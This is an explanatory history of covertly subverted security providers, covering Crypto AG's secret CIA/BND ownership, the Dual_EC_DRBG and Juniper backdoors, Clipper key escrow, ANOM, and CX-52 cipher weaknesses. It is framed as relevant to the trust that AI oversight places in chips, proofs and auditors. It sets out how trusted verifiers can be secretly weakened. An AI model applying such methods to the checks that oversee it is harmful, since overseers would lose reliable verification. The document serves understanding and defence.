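# Secretly compromised security providers: Crypto AG, Dual_EC_DRBG and what they mean for AI oversight

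## Trusted security providers and the ways they can be compromised

A security provider is a company, standards body, auditor or device maker that others rely on for security they cannot fully check themselves. Embassies buy cipher machines, banks license software libraries and programmers take algorithms from published standards, but few of them can tell whether the product would survive an expert attack. Covert subversion means secretly controlling or weakening a security provider while its users go on trusting it. Oversight of AI developers raises the same problem wherever an inspector would have to trust a chip, a proof system or an auditor instead of examining the models directly.

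Buyers of a cipher machine, like users of a cryptographic standard, cannot tell from the output whether the system is secure. Text encrypted with a strong cipher looks random, and so does text encrypted with a cipher that an agency has rigged so it can break it. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) describes an extreme case, worked out by the cryptographers Young and Yung, in which an algorithm leaks the user's key to the saboteur through its output, yet no feasible test can distinguish that output from the output of an unsabotaged version.

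Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the inventor Boris Hagelin opened in 1952, is the older of the two cases. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, whose authors advised the journalists who later exposed the operation, the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970. They wanted it to sell machines whose ciphers they could break, which they called "readable". The German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television revealed the ownership in February 2020, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020).

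The other case is Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm for producing random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2006. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, designed it. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) argues from documents and news reports that the NSA had built in a backdoor, a deliberate hidden weakness that lets someone who knows of it defeat the protection. NIST warned against the algorithm in 2013 and later withdrew it (Project Bullrun, *Dual EC DRBG*). By then the network-equipment maker Juniper had built it into its products, where an intruder tampered with it. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs that incident.

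| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 1951 | American officials reject a revised plan to compensate Hagelin for selling only readable machines; an unwritten understanding grows up anyway | Crypto Museum |
| November 1960 | Hagelin and the CIA sign a licensing agreement that limits which countries may buy secure machines | Crypto Museum |
| March 1965 | The NSA delivers the cipher design for Crypto AG's first electronic machine | Crypto Museum |
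| June 1970 | The CIA and the BND buy Crypto AG in equal shares | Crypto Museum |
| June 1994 | The CIA becomes sole owner | Crypto Museum |
| June 2006 | NIST publishes the standard containing Dual_EC_DRBG | Bernstein and colleagues |
| August 2007 | Two Microsoft researchers announce that the algorithm may contain a backdoor | Bernstein and colleagues |
| 2008 | Juniper adds the algorithm to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices | Checkoway and colleagues |
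| September 2013 | Newspapers link the algorithm to an NSA programme against encryption; NIST recommends against using it | Project Bullrun |
| June 2015 | NIST publishes a revised standard without it | Project Bullrun |
| December 2015 | Juniper discloses unauthorised code in ScreenOS | Checkoway and colleagues |
| February 2020 | Journalists disclose who owned Crypto AG | DW |

### Keys, keystreams and random numbers

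Encryption transforms a message so that only someone with the right secret, called the key, can recover it. Today a key is a string of bits. An eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key can still try every possible key. A longer key makes this harder because each additional bit doubles the number of keys to try.

A cipher's effective key length may be shorter than advertised. Crypto Museum's *Exploitable weaknesses in a cipher system* gives the example of the PX-1000, a pocket text terminal that Philips re-released in the 1980s with a cipher from the NSA. The new cipher took a 64-bit key, which sounded stronger than the 56-bit key of the cipher it replaced. When the museum reverse-engineered the algorithm, it found that only 32 of the 64 bits had any effect. This makes a search through all possible keys about 4.3 billion times shorter, so a search that would have taken a year takes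 0.007 seconds.

Many ciphers, including those in Crypto AG's machines, expand the key into a keystream, a random-looking sequence that the machine combines with the message. Suppose the message is 1011 and the keystream is 0110. Adding them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives the encrypted text 1101. The recipient's machine has the same key, so it produces the same keystream and adds it again to get 1011 back. The encryption is secure only if the keystream is hard to predict. An attacker who guesses part of the message can add it to the encrypted text to recover that part of the keystream. If the attacker can work out the rest of the keystream from that part, they can read the rest of the message too. Cryptographers call this a known-plaintext attack, and a sound cipher has to withstand it.

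Software makes keys from unpredictable numbers. To produce them, a computer collects a little physical randomness, cleans it up into a short secret seed, and feeds the seed to an algorithm called a random number generator, which stretches it into a longer sequence. The algorithm is deterministic. As Bernstein and colleagues explain, anybody who knows the seed can compute every number that follows, so a good generator must reveal nothing about its internal state.

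Predictable random numbers are dangerous because computers send some of them unencrypted. When two machines set up a secure connection, each sends a fresh random number, called a "nonce", to make the session unique, and uses other numbers from the same generator to make its secret keys. An eavesdropper can record the nonce, work out the generator's internal state from it, and run the generator forward to get the secret keys and decrypt the recorded conversation. This attack does not break the cipher, so a stronger one would not help. Project Bullrun adds that such an attacker can also forge authenticated messages.

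Statistical tests on the output are of limited help. Researchers found a bias in the numbers from Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST adopted it, but the bias is a separate defect, and measuring it does not show whether somebody holds a secret that makes the numbers predictable.

### Five routes of compromise

The most thorough way to subvert a security provider is to own it. After the purchase of Crypto AG, the US government controlled nearly every aspect of the business, including hiring, algorithm design and the choice of sales targets, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020). *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, notes that the deal stayed hidden from nearly all the company's employees, so the sales staff could vouch for the product in good faith.

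An agency that can design the algorithm does not need to own the company. Crypto AG's first electronic machine, the H-460, ran on a cipher that the NSA had delivered in 1965, while Hagelin still owned the firm. Peter Jenks, an NSA cryptologist, had found a way to design its keystream circuit so that the output looked random but the NSA could still exploit it. According to Crypto Museum, the earlier licensing agreement had only let the CIA keep secure machines away from certain countries, whereas control of the design let the agencies place exploitable machines anywhere.

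A public standard can also be compromised, even though anyone can read it, because a published algorithm can hide a weakness in its parameters, the fixed numbers it works with. Dual_EC_DRBG uses two such constants, P and Q, and the NSA supplied both. Whoever generated them could have kept a trapdoor value, a secret number that makes an otherwise infeasible computation easy. The holder could then use one visible output to predict all later ones. A programmer who checked the software against the standard would find nothing wrong, because the software would follow the standard exactly.

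A security provider can also be compromised through its default settings. NIST's draft standard offered four generators, so nobody had to pick the suspect one. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the preferred or default generator in BSAFE, its cryptographic library. A developer who left the settings alone would have received it. Bernstein and colleagues say the payment partly explains why an algorithm that experts had condemned in 2007 was still in use six years later.

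Finally, someone can alter a product that is already on the market. Juniper was itself a victim of this when an unknown party inserted unauthorised code into ScreenOS. Checkoway and colleagues found that the change that made customers' encrypted connections breakable replaced only a few constants, including Juniper's own value for Q.

These methods differ in how many people they expose and how many must keep the secret, two of the criteria by which Schneier and colleagues grade weaknesses. A flaw in a standard affects everyone who follows it, which suits mass surveillance but also endangers the saboteur's own side, whereas a change to one customer's device can target that customer. Owning Crypto AG meant maintaining a front of trustees and shell companies for decades, while planting a trapdoor value could in principle involve only the few people who generated the constants. The methods can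 also be combined. Bernstein and colleagues describe the Dual_EC_DRBG affair as a coordinated attack on the whole chain, from designing the generator and publishing favourable evaluations to steering the standards bodies and paying developers.

### Nobody but us

An agency that weakens a product its own country also uses needs some reason to think that enemies can't exploit the weakness. The American term for that reason is NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". It is the belief that only the agency that knows of a weakness can exploit it. *Nobody But Us*, Buchanan's essay for the Hoover Institution, describes NOBUS as the NSA's way of dealing with the fact that friends and adversaries now use the same software. It quotes the former NSA director Michael Hayden, who said that if exploiting a flaw takes "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement", the agency has no legal or ethical obligation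 to get it patched.

Hayden's test relies on an advantage in computing power, which shrinks over time. TEA1, a cipher for the radio networks of police and other services, had a nominal 80-bit key that the algorithm internally cut to 32 bits. According to Crypto Museum, researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue discovered this in 2021 and could break the cipher in a minute on an ordinary laptop, compared with twelve hours on a laptop from 1998.

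A trapdoor value gives more durable exclusivity. An outsider could calculate the one for Dual_EC_DRBG from the published constants only by solving a mathematical problem that nobody is publicly known to be able to solve at that size. Schneier and colleagues therefore rate the saboteur's control over who can exploit the weakness as high, even after it becomes public. But someone could still steal the value, or replace the constants with new ones, as an intruder did at Juniper. NOBUS is an estimate of what other people can do, and Buchanan asks how an agency could establish that another nation lacks the same method.

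### Declared access and honest mistakes

Some built-in means of access are publicly announced. On 16 April 1993 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip, a microcircuit designed by government engineers to scramble telephone calls. Each device would have two unique keys, which the manufacturer would deposit in two separate databases under independent custodians. Officials with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both keys and decode the calls, an arrangement called key escrow. In *The Clipper Chip*, a technical summary from the same month, Denning (1993) described the chip's cipher, Skipjack, as a classified algorithm with 80-bit keys.

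The Clipper chip's key escrow scheme was voluntary, so people could read the terms and refuse, and they mostly did. Crypto Museum records that privacy groups disputed whether the government deserved that much trust and that the public did not take to the device. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to disable the escrow while keeping the chip's strong encryption. Crypto AG's customers had no comparable chance to object, because they did not know their machines were compromised. The difference between the two cases lies in what users knew and has little to do with how strong the protection was. The same is true of the Data Encryption Standard of the 1970s. The NSA wanted a 48-bit key, IBM had planned 64 bits, and they settled on 56, but the key length was public. Schneier and colleagues therefore class the change as a weakening but not a surreptitious one.

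Clipper was not fully open, because its algorithm stayed classified. Instead of publishing it, the White House offered an independent panel of cryptographers access to it. Buyers would have known about the escrow keys, but they would have had to trust the panel that there was no hidden way to decrypt their communications.

Subversion can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. In September 2006, Debian, a family of Linux operating systems, shipped a flawed version of the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. A volunteer had deleted some lines that his debugging tools had flagged as probable bugs, but those lines fed randomness to the library's random number generator. Only 15 bits of randomness remained, which gave 32,768 possible starting points, few enough for an attacker to list every key the system could produce. Nobody noticed until May 2008. Schneier and colleagues believe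 it was an accident, but they point out that a saboteur could have given the same explanation, since an honest engineer without training in cryptography might well have made the same change.

It is generally hard to tell whether a weakness is deliberate, because a competent saboteur will choose one that looks like ordinary carelessness. Even a suggestive name may not be enough to tell. In 1999 people found a cryptographic key labelled _NSAKEY in a Microsoft operating system and suspected a backdoor. Microsoft denied it, and Crypto Museum considers several innocent explanations plausible, including a backup key and incompetence.

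Proof of intent therefore tends to come from documents and people. The evidence on Crypto AG is about as good as such evidence gets, because journalists obtained a 96-page internal CIA history and an oral history that German intelligence officers had compiled. The evidence on Dual_EC_DRBG is thinner, and careful writers describe it differently. Buchanan states that the NSA placed the backdoor, while Schneier and colleagues call it alleged. The New York Times wrote in 2013 that classified memos "appear to confirm" it. The algorithm's two constants cannot settle the question, because they would look the same if an honest designer had generated them and then destroyed the number that links them.

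## How the CIA and the BND came to own Crypto AG

American influence over Crypto AG grew in stages. In the 1950s it depended on a friendship and some unwritten promises. It was based on a contract starting in 1960, and on ownership of the shares starting in June 1970. Hagelin took part willingly for most of that time, and the agencies moved to a firmer arrangement when they feared the existing one would fail.

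### An agreement between friends

Hagelin met William Friedman, later the NSA's chief cryptologist, in 1937. They got on at once and stayed in touch for thirty years. The M-209, the US Army's wartime version of Hagelin's cipher machine, made him rich. An American typewriter company had built about 140,000 of them by the end of the war. *The Gentleman's Agreement* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) reconstructs what happened next using Friedman's papers, which the NSA released in 2014 with heavy redactions.

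After the war most countries used Hagelin's machines, and American codebreakers could read the messages encrypted on them. The wheels in those machines advanced one step at a time. In his new model, the CX-52, they moved irregularly, which defeated the existing methods of attack. In 1951 Friedman proposed that Hagelin keep selling everyone machines that the Americans could break, while the CIA controlled sales of the CX-52, and that Hagelin receive US$700,000 as compensation. American officials rejected the plan twice, but Hagelin acted as if they had agreed and kept the Americans informed about his customers.

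The talks lasted years because the officials could not agree among themselves. In December 1953 Hagelin reached a deal with Ralph Canine, the first director of the NSA. Hagelin would not sell certain countries the CX-52 or any machine using one-time tape (a strip of random characters that encrypts only one message and, used properly, makes it unbreakable). He would also report on his customers and give the United States first refusal if he ever sold the company. Two days later the board that oversaw American communications intelligence rejected the deal. Some members objected to giving Hagelin the list of forbidden countries because he would have learned from it whose messages the NSA wanted to read.

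Friedman went to Hagelin's home in Zug in February 1955 with a simpler offer. Hagelin would withhold secure machines from the listed countries. He would receive no payment, but in return the NSA would write the manuals for the CX-52 and recommend it to NATO. Friedman told his superiors in *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)* (1955) that Hagelin accepted "with alacrity". According to Reuvers and Simons, Hagelin turned down a letter of confirmation because he wanted nothing on paper.

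Friedman's report also shows how the arrangement worked in practice. Hagelin and his son Bo went through their customers country by country, giving models and quantities. When Friedman asked whether the Egyptians had complained about not getting the CX-52, Hagelin said, "We just stopped talking about the CX". The company had offered the Egyptians an older design, and they were satisfied with it. Friedman suggested treating Yugoslavia as a Soviet satellite for the time being, and Hagelin agreed.

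Kornbluh, drawing on reporting about the leaked CIA history, describes a handshake deal that let the NSA dictate where the company sold breakable machines. Friedman's papers suggest that the NSA's control was looser. The agency failed to keep its side of the bargain, as the NATO recommendation never came and the NSA's codebreakers still refused to share the list of countries. By late 1957 Hagelin had covertly sold 347 CX machines to countries in Asia and the Middle East that the Americans didn't want to have them. He also complained that he could not compete with the German electronics company Siemens under these restrictions, and by 1957 he was thinking of selling his firm to it, according to the National Security Archive (2020), a Washington research centre that published a guide to the papers.

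The Americans still had leverage over Hagelin because they owned large stocks of surplus M-209s and could ruin his sales by releasing them. Howard Barlow, who became his NSA contact in 1956, felt sure of Hagelin's loyalty partly because Hagelin understood this threat.

### The licence and the purchase

In 1958 the NSA handed the negotiations to the CIA, which first offered to buy the company outright for US$2 million, plus US$50,000 a year for at least five years. Accountants then found that the firm was worth less than the offer, and the NSA, whose consent the CIA needed, withdrew in October 1959. The CIA settled for the licence of November 1960, which Crypto Museum describes as the old understanding put into writing. Hagelin could sell anything to NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, while a chart attached to the contract governed sales to everyone else. He received US$600,000 for lost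 sales and US$75,000 a year as a consultant, through a Swiss company set up for the purpose. The payments came to about US$1.3 million over the life of the licence.

The contract let the agencies ask Hagelin for more. In 1963 the NSA tightened the restrictions, and the CIA paid Hagelin extra for the sales he would lose. It also paid him US$10,000 a year to seek customers in countries that might bring no profit but whose traffic the NSA wanted to read. Hagelin was by then helping to place weak machines as well as withholding strong ones. He persuaded Brazil, for example, to exchange the one-time-tape machines it had bought for a model whose traffic could be read.

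However, the licence would last only as long as the ageing Hagelin kept the company. In January 1967 an official of the French cipher bureau offered to buy the company on behalf of the French and West German governments. Hagelin told the CIA, but the Americans hesitated for more than two years. The NSA did not want the French involved and at one point suggested that the Germans go ahead alone. It agreed to a purchase in September 1969, on condition that the CIA and the BND be equal partners and France have no share.

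The BND could not cover its half of the price from its ordinary budget and did not want to tell German politicians, so it asked Siemens to pay and become half-owner. Siemens agreed at first but backed out in December 1969. The BND then briefed the Chancellor's intelligence coordinator, who found the money. Hagelin sold the company on 4 June 1970, at the age of 77, and on 12 June the BND passed half of the shares to the CIA.

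Published accounts disagree about the price of Crypto AG. Crypto Museum gives 25 million Swiss francs, which it converts to about US$7 million, while Kornbluh, writing in the Washington Post, gives US$5.75 million. These are probably the same payment, since a dollar bought roughly 4.3 francs in 1970, making 25 million francs about US$5.8 million. The US$7 million figure seems to come from the negotiations. The Germans had expected to pay between 25 and 30 million francs, and the top of that range is about US$7 million. The two agencies had also planned to contribute US$3.5 million each, which adds up to the same amount.

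### What each layer knew

Much of the legal structure for hiding the new owners already existed. Around 1950, Hagelin had put his company under a holding company in Liechtenstein to reduce his taxes. A local law firm, Marxer and Goop, appeared as the holding company's owner, but the real owner was whoever held its bearer share certificates. Hagelin had transferred these to a private foundation. The lawyers did not discuss their clients' affairs, so anyone who asked them about the ownership would learn nothing.

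The agencies kept this structure and added to it. A German government office that manages federal property provided the money, and a Munich fiduciary (a firm that holds assets for others) used it to buy the rights from Hagelin's foundation. The fiduciary passed its claim to the property office, which passed it to the BND. Crypto Museum's account indicates how much each participant understood.

| Participant | Part it played | What it knew |
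|---|---|---|
| Marxer and Goop, Liechtenstein | Appeared as owner of the holding company | Took the Munich fiduciary for the owner; did not know of the BND |
| Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft, Munich (now KPMG) | Bought Hagelin's rights | Took the federal property office for the owner; did not know of the CIA |
| Federal property office | Supplied the money and passed on the shares | Knew that the shares went to the BND |
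| Siemens | Advised on designs; stood ready to pose as owner | Knew of the BND, which had offered it half the company |
| Head of Motorola | His firm built the electronics for a later machine | Believed that Siemens owned Crypto AG and that the CIA and NSA supplied designs |
| French and Swedish intelligence | Friendly services outside the deal | Were meant to think that Siemens was the owner, but knew or guessed more |
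| Crypto AG's chief executive in 1970 | Ran the firm | Knew the real owners |
| Most employees | Designed, built and sold the machines | Did not know of either agency |

An investigator who questioned the lawyers or the fiduciary could have received an honest but wrong answer about who owned Crypto AG. If suspicion grew anyway, Siemens could claim to own it. The claim would have been believable because Siemens gave Crypto AG technical help through an advisory board and later supplied managers.

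Secrecy also helped the company defend itself. After press allegations in the 1990s, its chief executive, Armin Huber, issued a statement denying them. He argued that the Liechtenstein holding company made third-party involvement impossible, but it only prevented customers from checking whether a third party was involved.

### A few informed managers

The owners set policy at periodic conferences, and their instructions reached the factory as technical advice. The BND worked through the ZfCh, West Germany's cipher authority, which passed its requirements to the advisory board at Siemens. The CIA and the NSA sent experts under the name of a cover company, Intercom Associates. Some visited Crypto AG and others worked with Motorola. An engineer in Zug who saw a cipher come from outside could therefore assume that the company had hired consultants.

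This required very few people inside the company, provided that one of them was in charge. Sture Nyberg, Hagelin's former plant manager, was chief executive until 1975 and knew who the owners were. His successor, Heinz Wagner, came from Siemens with no experience of cryptography and took a technical course at the NSA before he started. Managers would tell engineers to replace an algorithm of their own design with one from outside the company. The engineers could usually see that the replacement was weaker, but they did not know why the company wanted it.

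Giving orders was not always enough, because a conscientious employee could undo the agencies' work by accident. NSA visitors noticed in August 1970 that the engineers modified machines for almost any customer who asked. When Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, secured a voice encryptor used by the Syrian army, the NSA lost access to its traffic. Wagner dismissed him in 1977. The CIA and the NSA had wanted to keep him, because a resentful former employee might talk, and the NSA even tried to find him another job without his knowledge.

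Frutiger told a Swiss newspaper in 2020 that he had known about the operation, had cooperated with it, and had left voluntarily for reasons of conscience. The minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola support the first claim, since they list him as attending alongside CIA and NSA representatives. The agencies' own files contradict the rest. Some people at Crypto AG may have been partly informed, and both they and the agencies may later have found it convenient to describe this differently.

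Two replacements from Siemens struggled with customers' complaints and suspicious colleagues. Around 1980, Swedish intelligence helped the owners recruit Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor from Linköping, as a scientific adviser. He reported directly to the chief executive and ran no department. Engineers and customers respected his academic standing. He would admit that an older cipher had weaknesses, point out that it predated him, and promise to repair it. According to Crypto Museum, the hardest part of his job was explaining to colleagues why their stronger designs needed changing.

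### Rival manufacturers

The agencies had anticipated that suspicious governments might buy from other manufacturers. BND sources told Crypto Museum that Western services approached any company that wanted to make cipher equipment and encouraged it to produce machines whose messages they could read. Companies that cooperated got help with algorithms and export licences. The museum lists more than a dozen manufacturers under some degree of control, among them Philips, Siemens, Motorola and Datotek. It relies on CIA and BND documents that are not public, and "control" evidently ranged from a friendly understanding to a planted employee. At TeleSecurity Timmann, a small firm near Munich whose owner had already agreed to cooperate, a BND engineer worked undercover for years and developed the algorithms.

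After years of complaints about its Crypto AG machines, Egypt switched to Mils Electronic, an Austrian company that was under the BND's influence at the time. It is unclear how much that influence harmed Egypt, because most Mils equipment used one-time tape or similar systems, which no hidden change to an algorithm could weaken. Crypto Museum thinks the influence probably affected only the company's other machines.

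Chile threatened to buy from Datotek. Widman replied that Datotek would not get an export licence. He could safely say this because he knew the NSA would back him. He also offered Chile a cipher made exclusively for it, and Chile stayed with Crypto AG.

The agencies went further with Turkey and made a counterfeit machine. Philips and Siemens had developed a secure machine called Aroflex for NATO, and Siemens sold a civilian version whose messages Dutch naval intelligence could read with a special device. The NSA discovered that Turkey planned to order more Aroflex machines than it needed for NATO and use the surplus for its diplomats. Turkey refused the civilian version, probably because it expected that version to be insecure. So the NSA, Philips and a Dutch intelligence service produced a special Aroflex for Turkey that looked genuine but was a modified civilian machine inside. The Dutch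 device could not break it, but by then faster computers could.

Gretag, a Swiss company, was the main exception. Its founder, Edgar Gretener, would not cooperate, and the chemical group Ciba-Geigy, which took over the company after his death in 1958, repeatedly declined to sell it. A former BND officer called Gretag the greatest danger to the operation. Crypto AG cut its prices to keep customers who were considering Gretag, and smear campaigns targeted Gretag's products. By about 1980 the NSA could read 96 per cent of the messages it intercepted from electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced, compared with roughly 7 per cent from new Gretag machines. Those figures come from the agencies' own accounts, but they suggest that customers of an independent supplier were much better protected against the NSA.

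Gretag also lost its independence in 1991, when the American telephone company AT&T bought it after the CIA had pushed for the purchase. The CIA wanted control of the devices that protected SWIFT, the messaging system between banks. Shortly before the purchase, Gretag had sold that part of its business to a new Swiss firm, Omnisec, without knowing that the CIA owned Omnisec too.

### How far the two owners restrained each other

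The CIA and the BND had different interests, so each limited what the other could do. They argued over appointments and rejected each other's candidates for head of research. They also disagreed about which countries should get secure machines. Their initial agreement allowed all NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland to buy machines whose messages the agencies could not read, but the NSA kept removing allies from the list, including Spain, Greece, Italy, Turkey and eventually Belgium. The BND wanted to keep two versions of each cipher and opposed selling the readable version to its allies.

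Widman valued this tension and thought shared ownership had kept the partners honest with each other. But they were disputing which governments to exempt, and neither represented the customers in general. Insiders had advocated for the exemptions that lasted longest, but nobody did so for Iran or Argentina. Hagelin had insisted that Sweden and Switzerland should have secure equipment, and Widman made the Swedish exemption a condition of working for the agencies.

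The partners did not fully trust each other. They shared intercepted messages but apparently kept their decrypted results to themselves. In 1972 the NSA refused to tell the ZfCh how to break the H-460, a machine whose cipher the NSA had designed before the purchase. A serious dispute followed in 1973, when the Germans found out that the Americans had been briefing Britain about the operation. The profits were easier to divide. Crypto AG sold more than 51 million francs' worth of equipment in 1975, about US$19 million at the time according to DW, and the BND used much of its share to pay for other operations.

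### Hans Bühler and the German exit

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's top salesmen, during a routine trip to Tehran. In an older account, Reuvers and Simons write that the Iranians suspected that the machines had a backdoor and interrogated Bühler three times a day for nine months. Crypto Museum later reported, based on the leaked files, that the charges were spying, bribery, illegal contacts and alcohol, and did not mention the equipment. The CIA concluded that Iran had probably taken him to bargain for an Iranian whom Switzerland had recently arrested. Both explanations may be partly right, since Iranian officials had questioned Bühler about the machines on earlier visits. He could not have told them much, because he knew nothing about the company's owners.

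Iran set bail at US$1 million. The BND offered to pay half, and the CIA agreed on 6 October, but the White House refused the next day. The BND then paid the full amount through the same property office that had bought the company. Bühler reached Zurich in January 1993. Crypto AG dismissed him in March, once more against the wishes of its owners, who wanted to keep him close. He contacted Frutiger and began talking to journalists. In March 1994 he said on television that the BND, not Siemens, was behind the company.

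By that time the Germans had decided to leave. The affair had made exposure more likely, profits had disappeared in the late 1980s, and the BND was increasingly uncomfortable helping the Americans spy on its European partners. The two agencies signed the terms of separation in December 1993. The CIA paid US$12 million in advance and the rest of the US$17.1 million valuation on 30 June 1994, when it became sole owner.

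The agreement promised the BND a continuing share of the intelligence. The CIA says it kept this promise, but a BND officer said the Americans began "improving" some of Crypto AG's algorithms, after which the Germans could no longer break them and depended on help from Sweden. No independent evidence settles the matter, and each side has a reason to prefer its own version. The German complaint is plausible because the special Aroflex for Turkey had already left messages readable to the Americans and unreadable to the Germans. Once it had sold its shares, the BND had no more means of checking a Crypto AG cipher than any other outsider with a good codebreaking department.

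The company was harder to sustain once the CIA owned it alone. Secure software was now widely available, and pressure on Swiss banks over money laundering, some of it from Washington, threatened the channel the CIA used to subsidise the firm. In January 2018 a Swedish entrepreneur, Andreas Linde, took over its product range and service contracts for a new company, Crypto International, while managers bought the Swiss business. The old company went into liquidation the next year. Linde may not have known about the CIA, but the Swiss government suspended his company's export licence when Crypto AG's ownership became public in 2020. Within months Crypto International was preparing to lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

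### ANOM

Shortly after the CIA gave up Crypto AG, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began running its own security provider. In 2018 it had broken up Phantom Secure, a Canadian encrypted-phone service. According to Courthouse News, Phantom Secure had about 20,000 users, most of them leaders of international criminal organisations. They all now needed a new supplier, and the FBI offered them ANOM with the help of an informant who had played a part in Phantom Secure. He received US$120,000 a year plus expenses and the prospect of a shorter sentence, according to Criminal Legal News.

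The ANOM phone had one working application, a messenger disguised as a calculator. A hidden routine sent a copy of every message to a separate server. Lawfare's *Legal Tetris and the FBI’s ANOM Program* explains that each encrypted message also carried the information needed to decrypt it, so the FBI did not have to break the encryption. The FBI also didn't need many salespeople, because criminals recommended the phones to one another. The Department of Justice counted 27 million messages and more than 12,000 devices sold to over 300 criminal syndicates in more than 100 countries.

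404 Media reports that the FBI at first had no legal approval to look at the messages the backdoor collected, and might have needed a separate order for every user. Australia had run a trial of the system, but its court order did not allow police to share the contents of messages abroad, according to the online encyclopaedia article *Operation Trojan Shield*. The FBI therefore arranged for a third country, which reporters identified in 2023 as Lithuania, to host the server and send the FBI the messages under a legal assistance treaty. According to American University, this also avoided accidentally intercepting the messages of people in the United States, where the law is stricter.

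As a result, the United States was the only country where agents could not use ANOM to investigate, as The Star's *The FBI's encrypted phone sting spied on thousands of criminals worldwide* (2021) points out. The FBI said that it filtered out messages from phones with an American country code, and Australian police reportedly monitored the phones known to be in the United States. Senator Ron Wyden objected that an agency may not ask a foreign partner to carry out surveillance that the agency could not legally do itself, Criminal Legal News reports. The legality of the arrangement is open to argument, but the FBI did have to justify itself to a court during the operation. 404 Media's *Cocaine in Private Jets and Sex Toys* describes documents that the FBI used to persuade a judge to let the collection continue.

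The FBI had to reveal the ANOM operation eventually because it wanted to prosecute the users, and it did so in June 2021, after about three years. By then, police had made more than 800 arrests and seized over 8 tons of cocaine, 250 firearms and US$48 million. Prosecutors in San Diego indicted 17 people for running or distributing ANOM, and the eight they extradited all pleaded guilty, according to the Department of Justice.

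## How Crypto AG's ciphers were weakened and kept weak

With one known exception, the backdoor in Crypto AG's rigged machines was a weakness in the cipher. An eavesdropper who knew about it still had to intercept the messages and break them by computer, but this took a feasible amount of computing power. ANOM phones, by contrast, sent the FBI everything it needed to decrypt each message. In 1998 the journalist Wayne Madsen suggested that Crypto AG's machines similarly transmitted the secret key along with the encrypted text. Crypto Museum considers his article mostly accurate but says he oversimplified this point. It knows of one machine that sent the key, the CSE-280, a voice encryptor that hid it in the preamble, the signal at the start of a transmission that synchronises the two ends.

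A weak cipher is harder to find than a key hidden in the transmission, because it adds nothing to what is sent. It is also harder for others to use. Anyone who learns where a machine hides its key can read the traffic, but breaking a weak cipher takes both a method of attack and the equipment to carry it out. The agencies came to this solution in stages, and at first they did not change the cipher at all.

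### Strong machines for approved customers

The CX-52, the machine that worried the Americans in the 1950s, looked rather like a cash register, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020). The operator set a dial to a letter, pulled a lever and read off the encrypted letter. According to Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52*, the machine had six wheels, each with a ring of pins that the user could make active or inactive. A drum of 32 sliding bars behind the wheels converted the pattern of active pins into a number, and the machine shifted the letter by that number of places. The sequence of these numbers was the keystream. The key consisted mainly of the choice of wheels, their order and the pin settings.

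Hagelin sold the CX-52 in several strengths, which he and Friedman told apart by secret suffixes that did not appear on the machine's label. The wheels of the CX-52a moved irregularly, while those of the weaker CX-52b moved by fixed amounts. The weakest, the CX-52c, worked like the wartime M-209, which American codebreakers could already read. Reuvers and Simons found in Friedman's papers that in February 1955 Hagelin listed Belgium with more than 200 of the "a" version and France with 80, while Brazil had 60 of the "c" version and Argentina 13. These figures alone do not show that Hagelin misled anyone, because some buyers may have had a good reason to choose the weakest version. Argentina, for example, already used M-209s and would have wanted compatible machines.

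By 1957, Hagelin told Friedman, the company was making every machine in three grades. Western countries got the best one, with full instructions, shielding against stray signals that could reveal the message, and the option of using one-time tape. Friendly neutral countries got a less flexible version. Customers in the Middle East, Asia and the Soviet bloc got a simpler mechanism that could not use one-time tape. The company also made two pocket devices that an ordinary user could not tell apart. The CD-57, for NATO and friendly countries, had a mechanism similar to the CX-52's, while the CD-55, which anyone could buy, worked like the M-209.

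Restricting sales did nothing about strong machines that countries already owned. Crypto Museum, citing Hagelin's memoirs, says 50 countries were using the CX-52 by the mid-1950s. The NSA could read their messages only if they used the machine badly.

### Manuals and the CX-52M

It was easy to use a CX-52 badly. Any machine of this type eventually repeats its keystream, and the number of letters before it does so is its cycle, or period. In older models each wheel advanced one step per letter, so anyone could calculate the cycle from the wheel sizes. For example, six wheels with 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47 positions would return to their starting positions together only after 2,756,205,443 letters, the product of the six numbers. In the CX-52 the pins also affected how far the wheels moved. This made the motion much harder for an attacker to predict, but the user could not easily calculate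 the cycle, and some settings made it short.

A short cycle is dangerous because the machine encrypts two stretches of text with the same keystream. An eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted stretch from the other, which cancels the keystream and leaves the difference between the two original texts. Correctly guessing a word in one text then reveals the corresponding letters in the other. The same thing happens when an operator sends two messages with the same key. Reuvers and Simons note that two such messages were enough to solve the M-209, and that German codebreakers in the Second World War could do it in under four hours.

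The cipher board of the Norwegian armed forces spent six weeks studying the CX machine in early 1952. It reported to NATO that users could very easily choose a setting with a short cycle, and that no known method could guarantee a long one. The Norwegians probably had an early prototype, and Hagelin may have fixed some of the faults they found. But the risk of short cycles remained, and according to Crypto Museum that was why neither the US Army nor NATO adopted the CX-52.

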